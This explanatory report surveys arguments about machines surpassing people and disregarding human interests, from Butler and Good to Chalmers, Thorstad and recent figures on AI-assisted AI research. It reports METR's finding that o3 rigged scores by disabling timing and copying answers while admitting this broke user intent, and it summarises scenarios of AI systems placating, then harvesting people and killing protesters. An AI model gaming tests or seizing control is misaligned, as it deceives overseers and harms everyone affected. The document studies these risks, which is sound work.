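# Futures in which machines surpass people and take no account of them

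## What Tia Ghose reported in 2013, and the terms of the debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do work for which people need intelligence. For more than 150 years, writers have wondered what would become of people if machines overtook them. Films tend to depict a war, but machines might also disregard people without being hostile to them. The machines, or an economy and a government that run on them, might operate without taking any account of human interests. This report calls that outcome disregard.

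In May 2013 the science journalist Tia Ghose wrote *Intelligent Robots Will Overtake Humans by 2100, Experts Say* and *Super-Intelligent Machines* (subtitled "7 Robotic Futures"), two short pieces on the subject for the popular science site Live Science. Ghose reported the individual views of a handful of scientists and futurists, but ran no study and argued for no conclusion of her own.

### Five people and seven futures

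Ghose used "singularity" to mean the point at which AI matches and then overtakes human intelligence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told her that he stood by the forecasts in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, that computers would be as smart as people by 2029 and billions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by 2045. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, would say only that human-level AI would come some time in the 21st century, within the lifetime of people already born. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, saw no sign of a singularity because the programs of the day lacked the common sense of a seven-year-old.

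In Live Science's first piece, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected an economy of copyable machine workers to double every week or month. He said that a society made mostly of robots would not fear the ruin of nature as people should. Joan Slonczewski, a microbiologist at Kenyon College who also writes science fiction, thought that people had been handing intelligent tasks to machines since the printing press. She thought people might end up like mitochondria, the once independent bacteria that now supply our cells with energy and do little else. Hibbard said that after the singularity, people could upgrade themselves with artificial parts and do almost anything that physics and the energy supply allowed, but he also saw strong financial incentives to use technology in ways that do not serve everyone.

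The phrase about a future "that doesn't take people into account" is Ghose's own, though she attributed the worry to unnamed "others". Her example, taken from Hibbard, was that self-driving cars might improve safety but also put millions of truck drivers out of work, and that nobody was planning for this. The phrase originally concerned jobs, and the machines in the example have no aims of their own.

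For the second piece Ghose promised six futures in her introduction and delivered seven.

| Future | What Ghose described | Whom she cited |
|---|---|---|
| Robot war | Robots vie with people for dominance and turn on their makers | Unnamed "apocalyptic visionaries" |
| Immortality | People move their minds into computers or replace failing organs, and death becomes rare | Kurzweil |
| Very fast growth | Copies of software become workers, and the economy outpaces people | Hanson |
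| Environmental destruction | Machines that need no air, water or food drain the Earth's resources | Hanson |
| Augmented humans | Implants make people smarter and stronger | Kurzweil |
| Mass unemployment | Machines outdo people at work, and developers give no thought to whom they displace | Kurzweil, Hibbard |
| People as vestigial organs | People lose their abilities until they only provide energy for the machines | Slonczewski |

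Immortality and augmentation are benign, since the machines in both serve human wishes. War is bad for people but an odd fit for disregard, because an enemy usually pays close attention to whomever it is fighting. Environmental destruction, mass unemployment and the vestigial future fit disregard well, because people suffer or fade in each although nobody sets out to hurt anyone. Fast growth might make everybody rich, but Ghose added that people might be unable to keep up with it.

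### Four terms

Ghose's sources switched freely between discussing machines as clever as people and machines billions of times cleverer, so separate terms are helpful. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do about all the intellectual work people can do. The champion chess and quiz-show programs that Davis had in mind in 2013 are not AGI, because each was good at one specialised task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

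"Exceeds" can mean different things. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He clearly doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

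The word *singularity* has been used more loosely than Ghose's definition suggests. She uses it for a milestone that machines pass. Vinge also used it for a point beyond which our existing models of the world stop working and we can no longer predict what happens. He found the word in a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about the accelerating pace of technology in general. Someone can therefore accept that machines will pass Ghose's milestone but deny that anything explosive or unknowable will follow.

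*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers, or people in general, want. Those wants can conflict. A stock-trading program may do exactly what its owner wants, take no account of anyone else, and help cause a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices. Hibbard gave Live Science this example of technology that people develop without considering whom it could damage.

### From Butler to Joy

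Hardly any of this was new in 2013. In 1863 Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, wrote a letter to The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the theory of evolution to engines and clocks. Butler argued that machines were changing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were giving them the power of self-regulation, which would be to them what intellect is to us. Over the ages, people would become the inferior race and stand to the machines as horses and dogs stand to people. The letter is partly a joke (it calls the courtship and marriage of steam engines still very remote), but Butler gives a serious reason for expecting the machines to be kind masters. They would need people to breed, feed and repair them, so "our interests are inseparable from theirs". By that reasoning, people could count on kindness only while the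 machines needed them, and Butler conceded that machines might one day reproduce without us. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

Butler's argument relied on gradual improvement over ages, but by 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and at some stage to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, explained how machines could surpass people. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every person at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human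 intelligence far behind. Good believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already foreseen unemployment and human scientists who "take a back seat", and had hoped that properly motivated machines would advise on the problems their own existence created. The roboticist Hans Moravec later argued that Butler's safeguard would not last. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, excerpted on organism.earth, he wrote that human culture still depends on living people, but only until machines can handle their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement, when "the new genetic takeover will be complete". Moravec did not mourn this prospect. In *After Life*, an adaptation of the book, Moravec (1989) worried instead that people might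 find themselves "grandly upstaged", listening as their machines explained great discoveries in baby talk, and he proposed that people become machines too.

Vinge argued that competition would keep automation advancing. Each advance brings such an economic and military advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought it impractical to confine a superhuman machine, counted human extinction among the possible results, and passed on the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's remark that governments with such powers might decide they no longer needed citizens. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robots, unlike bombs, could copy themselves, and that the firms developing them answered to profit and global competition. Joy also drew on a later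 book of Moravec's, in which robot industries compete for matter, energy and space until people can no longer afford to live, although Moravec allowed that taxation could keep people in comfort on the robots' output, perhaps for a long while. Joy also quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, condemning his crimes but admitting some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski described a gradual loss of control in which machines do not seize power and people do not decide to surrender it. People leave more and more choices to machines because the machines choose better, until the system is too complex for human judgment and turning it off "would amount to suicide".

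### The premises of a future of disregard

These writers disagree about dates, mechanisms and whether the outcome would be regrettable. Together, though, their worries form an argument with four premises, all of which are needed to conclude that the future would be both bad and lasting. A good reason to believe one premise may be no reason to believe the next. Good's intelligence explosion, for instance, bears on how far machines might surpass people but leaves open what the machines would then do.

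1. Machines surpass people. How far they must do so depends on the version. Good's explosion requires machines that can out-design their designers, whereas Hibbard's truck drivers lose their jobs to a machine that merely drives well enough and costs less.

2. The goals of the machines, or the systems they run, leave people out. There are two routes to this. An agent may have goals that give human interests no weight, without any wish to harm people, which is indifference. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of AI, took this line in 2010: it dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and located the more plausible danger in the scarce resources that human survival requires. Alternatively, competition and profit may produce the same result although no person or machine aims at it. That is neglect through incentives, and it is what Hibbard described.

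3. People come to harm. This does not follow from their being left out. A powerful machine with no interest in people might have no occasion to touch anything they need, and Butler's domesticated humans live better than wild ones because they are useful. Something has to connect the omission to an injury, as rising prices do in the passage from Moravec that Joy quotes.

4. People cannot reverse it. A government that notices mass unemployment can tax, spend and legislate, so long as it still holds power and still wishes to help. The premise requires that this kind of correction fail, whether because the machines resist it, because rivals would gain from any pause, or because people have come to depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off.

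## What it means to leave human interests out of account

The second of these premises, that machines or the systems they run leave people out, is hard to define because something that cares nothing for people may still treat them well. A farmer keeps his cows healthy because he sells their milk, but he would stop calling the vet for a sick cow if its milk no longer covered the bill. Butler's kindly machines treat us well for the same kind of reason. A definition therefore can't rely only on how machines treat people. An agent gives weight to a human interest if the effect on that interest can change what the agent does even when the agent has nothing else to gain. Disregard means giving human interests no weight in this sense.

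An economy has no aims, so the test for it is whether people can still change what the economy or the government does, for example by spending wages, voting, suing or striking. The two tests can give different results. A machine indifferent to people might run a bakery that feeds everyone who can pay. The machine takes no account of its customers' interests, but the market still responds to them as long as they have money.

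### Malice, indifference, neglect and misuse

An indifferent machine gives human interests no weight in its decisions. A malicious machine, which wants people to suffer or die, does not strictly speaking disregard their interests, because it counts harm to them as a reason to act.

Neglect through incentives does not require an agent that is indifferent to people. The owner of a haulage firm may be fond of her drivers and replace them anyway, because a rival that automates first will undercut her, and the rival may face the same pressure. In misuse, a person uses a machine against other people. The machine may obey its user perfectly, serving that person's interests and taking no account of the victims'.

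Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar separation. They hold that a machine could cause a catastrophe without being conscious, being hostile or intending harm, and they treat misaligned autonomous systems, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as distinct routes to catastrophe. These routes call for different remedies. A machine that faithfully does what its owner wants is no longer indifferent to the owner, but it can still harm others if the owner is a murderer, or a firm that must cut costs to survive.

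### Knowing what people want

A superintelligence would probably know what people want, but it could still leave their interests out of account. Knowing what people want helps an agent predict them, but doesn't by itself lead the agent to do anything for them. Fraudsters, for example, understand their victims' wishes very well and use that understanding to cheat them.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a modest real example. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, set programming tasks for OpenAI's model o3 and caught it rigging the scores. Asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that disabled the step needed for accurate timing and took the correct answer from the scoring software, which had already worked it out. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task,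 telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

This evidence has limits, most of which METR points out. An early version of o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on METR's larger set of tasks, although METR may have missed some cases. On some tasks, o3 reliably described its shortcuts as what the user wanted. o3 also ignored the purpose of a test in a setting where nobody's life or livelihood was at stake.

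Language models also show a gap between the values they profess and the values they act on. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about values, then a series of everyday dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts. Professed and enacted values correlated at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so the gap is not unique to machines. On average, the models' choices favoured much the same values as the people's did, so the gap does not amount to indifference. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found that the gap persisted even when models reasoned explicitly first.

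*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) is more worrying because it concerns requests for help with wrongdoing. It measured how often open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recognised a harm and gave harmful guidance anyway. The rate was 4% for trafficking and 79% for surveillance. The surveillance result shows that recognising a harm was not enough to stop the models from helping. Presumably their training had taught them to give much more weight to the harm of trafficking than to that of surveillance.

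### Survival, welfare and control

A machine might give weight to some human interests and none to others. The three that matter most here are survival, welfare (food, health, a life that goes well) and control over one's own future. Machines can disregard any one of these while respecting the other two. They might give every living person comfort and a say in public life, yet attach no importance to whether there is a next generation. People might survive and govern themselves, but live on poor land because machine industry has taken the good land. Or they might live long, pleasant lives with no control over their future.

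Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endpoints, two of which closely match these interests. Human extinction, the loss of survival, means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Permanent disempowerment, the loss of control, means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way to get it back. This could happen gradually and amid material prosperity.

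Their remaining endpoint is irreversible civilisational collapse, in which survivors can no longer preserve or rebuild the capacities that a viable human civilisation requires. Lasting impoverishment, the natural endpoint for welfare, differs somewhat from this, because people could go hungry while a machine economy flourished and only their share of it collapsed.

In each case, permanence is hard to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the failure of recovery each need separate support. For instance, people who hand decisions to machines are not disempowered while they can still take those decisions back. The endpoints may also overlap or share causes, so one cannot simply multiply the chances of avoiding each. If, purely for illustration, the chance of avoiding each of the three were 90%, the chance of avoiding all of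 them would be about 73% if they were independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

### A contented population

People ruled by machines could be healthy, amused and well fed, yet have no influence over anything important. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even lucky pets lack freedom, which people should not give up. The argument draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. A kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but can withdraw it at any time. People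 could not overthrow a superintelligence that changed its mind, so Sparrow concludes that even a friendly one would leave them unfree.

But domination is a different complaint from disregard. Sparrow objects to the power a machine would hold over people, no matter how much weight it gave to their wishes.

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) denies that such domination must be bad. Luck argues that if Sparrow were right, we should also hope that there is no God, however good, because nobody could overthrow God either. Parents also dominate their children, and arguably should. Luck then imagines a decadent humanity about to attack other civilisations across the galaxy, and prefers a friendly superintelligence that could stop the attack to one that could not. I don't think these examples give us a reason to trust any particular master, though, and Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence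 would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

Whether control is the only thing missing depends on why the population is content. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) imagines AI systems that win a war and then keep the survivors entertained to avoid further conflict. Many survivors fall in love with the systems that placate them. Once the machines have an economy that runs without people, they harvest the living world, including people, for materials and fuel. Even while people lived well, the machines gave their survival and welfare no more weight than their control, though nobody could have told this from how people were living. Only control would be missing if the machines would keep caring for people after it stopped being useful, and nothing would be missing if people could also take control back whenever they liked.

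### Who intends to kill

That story belongs to a taxonomy of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all people. Critch and Tsimerman sort such events with a decision tree. The first branch is whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. If somebody did, the tree divides by where the intent lay:

- **States.** Rival countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and the exchanges escalate into a global war.
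- **Institutions.** A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen for which only its own staff have a vaccine.
- **Individuals.** Small groups that want humanity gone rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works.
- **AI itself.** The victorious machines harvest the people they had kept content.

Every omnicide fits at least one category, and placing each in the first that fits prevents overlap. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if it grew out of an attempt to kill only some people, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent.

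The tree covers only survival, and it leaves out extinction through falling birth rates. It also has no separate branch for indifference, so machines that give human lives no weight can fall into different categories. Machines that harvest people for fuel intend to kill them, so they belong in the last category. Other machines might poison the air as a by-product of their factories without intending any deaths, which would put them in a different category.

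### From robot workers to empty fields

The unintentional scenario in the taxonomy comes closest to neglect through incentives. It begins in 2026 and reaches its turning point around 2030, though the order of events matters more than the dates. Each step depends on a claim that the earlier steps do not establish.

| What happens | What needs its own argument |
|---|---|
| Language models take over business correspondence, and humanoid robots become common helpers | Machines become able and cheap enough to do nearly all physical and office work |
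| People befriend robots, and some countries grant them rights and let AI systems hold office | Legislatures would create a class of legal persons that could outnumber human voters |
| Robots join the workforce as legal persons and become the main producers and consumers | People lose ownership and income as well as jobs, and robots spend their earnings on other things |
| Solar panels and machine infrastructure earn more than crops, and food runs short | People cannot pay enough for food to keep farms in business |
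| People protest, and machines kill violent protesters "as pests" | No government, army or charity can or will protect people |
| Farming ends worldwide, and most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects | No region holds out, and nobody reverses the change in time |

The third step looks the weakest. A robot that makes things is a producer, but it becomes a consumer only if it needs or wants things and can pay for them. In the scenario, the robots pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators and supporters. That money could buy a great deal of food. A famine would follow only if the charities neglected hungry people and the dividends reached too few of them. Critch and Tsimerman do not explain why either would happen.

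Solar panels displace crops altogether only when people have almost nothing left to spend, because hungry people with money push up the price of food and make farming profitable. Even then, a law that reserved farmland or a tax that paid for food could prevent the famine, so the scenario also requires people to lose their political power.

The killing of the protesters is intentional, which is awkward for a story in which nobody is supposed to have the goal of killing humans. This need not make the whole omnicide intentional, because most of the victims starve for other reasons. But the killings help explain why resistance fails, and without them the story would need another explanation.

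### Gorillas, ants and horses

The computer scientist Stuart Russell speaks of the "gorilla problem": gorillas are much stronger than people, but their future now depends on what people, a cleverer species, decide. The comparison shows that physical strength does not secure control, and that a species can lose control even if no one wishes it harm. It is less clear what the comparison implies about survival. People have destroyed much of the gorillas' habitat, but they have also set up reserves, so at least some people take account of gorillas.

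*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence could be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The ant analogy implies an even wider gap. Builders who level an anthill to lay a road do not hate ants. They may know the ants are there, but they give the ants' interests no weight. The analogy is a poor argument that machines would drive people extinct, because builders destroy only the colonies in their way and ants in general are thriving. Such indifference would threaten everyone only if machines took over nearly everything people need, as they do in the farmland scenario.

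Horses are a better comparison for Hibbard's truck drivers, because people relied on horses' work until they found something cheaper. Economists' principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that this did not guarantee that horses would be kept from the glue factory once cars arrived. Unlike a horse, though, a driver who loses her job keeps any property and political rights she had, and may be able to live on them.

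Gorillas, ants and horses had no part in designing human beings, but people choose how to train machines, test the results and decide whether to release them, and they could decline to build the most dangerous ones. How reassuring this is depends on whether designers can give machines the goals they intend. METR notes that o3 cheated even though developers have a commercial reason to eliminate cheating.

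## Whether machines will surpass people in mind and body

A machine that gives human interests no weight does mostly minor harm while people can still outthink it and do without it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examined how long those conditions are likely to last. He restated Good's short passage about the ultraintelligent machine as an argument whose steps a reader can accept or reject one by one.

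### From human-level machines to superintelligence

Chalmers claims that there will be machines at least as intelligent as an average person within centuries, machines more intelligent than the cleverest person within decades after that, and superintelligence within a further few decades. By superintelligence he means machines as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. These predictions assume that there are no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so his argument does not depend on whether the machines are conscious.

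Chalmers offers two arguments that machines can reach human-level intelligence. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, made of parts that obey physical laws, so we should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. A critic can reply that the mind has a non-physical part that affects behaviour, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers finds neither reply very plausible but doesn't regard the matter as settled. In 2010 he thought human-level AI within three decades would be surprising, but more likely than not before 2100.

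The step to machines cleverer than any person depends on how people build the first human-level ones. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Perfectly simulating a brain has a similar drawback, because the simulation can't be made more accurate. Machine learning, in which a program acquires its abilities from data, looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning procedure or train for longer. They also use it to build today's leading systems. To reject this step, someone would have to hold that humans happen to be at the upper limit of intelligence, or of what humans can build, and either would be quite a coincidence.

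Superintelligence needs a stronger assumption. Chalmers assumes that a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can design a successor that improves on it by a similar proportion, and so on. He calls this the proportionality thesis and points out that it might fail, since a 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, the machines would never get more than about 21% beyond their original designers. With a steady 10% gain, fifty generations would make them more than a hundred times as intelligent, though such a number may not mean much.

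Chalmers also shows that the argument does not depend on there being a single quantity called intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. The link could be weak, in which case programs might become vastly better at writing programs but only slightly better at medicine or diplomacy.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

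Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then quickly go far beyond it. An intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, so advocates of an intelligence explosion usually assume much faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Curves of this shape have misled people before. A famous 1960 model fitted one to the world's population, which was then growing very quickly, and the curve reached infinity in 2026.

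Thorstad gives several reasons to expect progress to slow. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. Drug companies won approval for over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and for fewer than one in the 2000s. Clever machines might do research better than people, but the remaining problems would still be the harder ones. A single slow step can also hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest did not change, the process would run only ten times faster, and mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

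He is also unimpressed by Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which amounts to a remark about Turing. Chalmers says that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. This is one observation from the early days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made. And it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything at all.

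Diminishing returns did not stop progress in computer chips, however. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, by the estimate Thorstad cites, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies spent more money and hired more researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, provided that the capacity for work grows faster than the work required. The product of AI research is itself a kind of researcher, so this capacity could grow without anyone hiring more people.

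The dispute also depends on how large an explosion people mean. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will be sustained until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, but its version requires only a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year.

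### What AI now contributes to AI research

*When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

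Anthropic runs a more controlled test on each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Machines have done less well at deciding what to work on, although they are improving at this too. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined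 work, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic also deliberately picked 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The choice of moments favors the models over the researchers, so the results are more useful for comparing one model with the next.

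Machines get their strongest results when somebody has already set the goal and the way to score it. Cheating is also a danger in these cases, as happened when o3 rigged its scores. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a tireless assistant with poor judgment could still speed up progress a great deal. The company has an obvious interest in believing this. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) collected some of the reactions. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" alongside much sincere belief, and Matthew Barnett, co-founder of an automation company, thought that shortages of data and computing power stood in the way.

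### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A one-off boost to research and a runaway process would look much the same at first. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a growing role for AI in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained cycle of improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what would. They ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. For that to happen, the following product has to exceed 1:

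*return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability*

"Efficiency" here refers to training methods, which are more efficient when a developer needs less computing power to reach a given standard. Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

Suppose that researchers make AI training 2.7 times as efficient. Judging by past data, this would raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, by about 6.5 points. If each point made research about 15% more productive, total research effort would rise by roughly the same factor as efficiency did. Efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that raising effort by some factor raises efficiency by the same factor. The extra effort would then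 produce another, equally large gain in efficiency. If each point added less than 15%, progress would slow unless people added researchers or chips, whereas if it added more, each gain would lead to a larger one without them.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. If the company's staff have since become four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but on this model it follows only if the feedback loop is strong enough, and so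 far it apparently isn't.

That conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Staff who estimate their own productivity probably exaggerate. Technical workers who answered a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would make each point worth only 2% to 4%. But the threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, though they also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly rise. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. They call their calculation very rough, and they expect each further point to be worth more than the last.

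Even a loop that passes the threshold can stall. AI might greatly improve one part of the training process, but progress could then be limited by another part that it can't improve. Some parts have little room for improvement. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its use. Progress also depends on experiments, which need a lot of computing power. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Even a brilliant automated researcher may not get much done if it has to wait for chips. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, add that digital researchers must still wait for the results of ever larger experiments, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing at will. They also worry about evaluation,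 because self-improvement requires some way to tell whether each new system is better, and nobody yet knows how to measure general ability far above the human level.

Each obstacle may have a way round it. When human text runs short, machines can learn from simulations and from their own attempts at a task, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), do not find the evidence for any of the technical obstacles overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. People could still hinder that acceleration. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

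### Long tasks, hard proofs and falling prices

Machines could surpass people without an intelligence explosion, by continuing to improve at the present rate. METR tracks this improvement by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take them twelve hours. The length has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven.

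METR's usual measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model rated at twelve hours would be expected to fail about half of the tasks of that length. The tasks also come mostly from software, so the figures are little guide to how models would do at teaching or nursing. And METR is running out of sufficiently long tasks. It could say only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, which was near the upper end of what it could measure.

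Mathematics gives a better idea of how capable machines have become. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, as well as hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced in one batch. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Other results on the list are only candidates, such as a claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems are for computers. Outside mathematics, AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

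Hardly anyone alive could do such mathematics. But a computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming quickly, which isn't true of most human work. A system can try a proof a thousand times and learn from each failure, but it can't run a school that many times to find out which methods produce decent adults. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to take off first. Chalmers's argument allowed for this weak link between the two. A breakthrough could close the gap, for example if a narrow system discovered how to learn new jobs from very little experience.

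The number of machines matters as well as their ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of running a given AI task by at least a factor of four each year. If this continued for a decade, which is a large assumption, a task that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost about a thousand dollars. Machines no cleverer than today's could then outnumber human experts in every field where they can do the work, much as Hanson expected in 2013. However, more advanced systems may need far more computing power, and people may spend much of the savings on them.

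### The seven-year-old and the coffee cup

Besides criticizing AI's lack of common sense, Davis told Live Science in 2013 that it was light-years behind the average seven-year-old in vision, language and intuition about how the physical world works. Machines have since clearly overtaken seven-year-olds in language. They can follow written instructions for a research project in mathematics and write up the results, which no child can do.

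Davis illustrated physical intuition with a cup of coffee. People who see someone overturn the cup just know that there will be a puddle on the floor. He thought a program would need a laborious simulation and the exact size and height of the cup. He was right that people don't need these, but programs don't need them either. A language model can predict that the coffee will end up on the floor without being given the measurements, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text how spills usually go.

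Common sense is harder to judge because the term covers so much. Anthropic observes that AI systems used to fail at explaining why a joke is funny and working out what somebody else believes, but later became good at both. Machines have a great deal of common sense if the term means knowing facts that everyone takes for granted. But it may also mean seeing which of those facts matter in a messy, unfamiliar situation, and doing well on an exam is weak evidence of that ability.

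Davis's objection is strongest when the child has to act. A seven-year-old who sees the cup begin to tip can catch it. To do that, she has to judge by sight where the cup is going and get her hand there in time, neither of which is needed to describe the puddle.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, bases a broader objection on much the same difference. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs on the thesis that language models are the wrong way to reach human-level intelligence. He favours "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the related worry that systems trained mainly on human writing inherit human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw experience. They add that many such systems working together might still far exceed human abilities.

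LeCun may be right that language models won't reach human level, but that offers little reassurance, because AMI Labs has raised about a billion dollars to build the kind of machine he thinks could. The recent mathematics also makes it harder to dismiss language models as merely repeating what people have written. His objection does weaken any forecast that extends today's progress in software to everything people do, especially with their hands.

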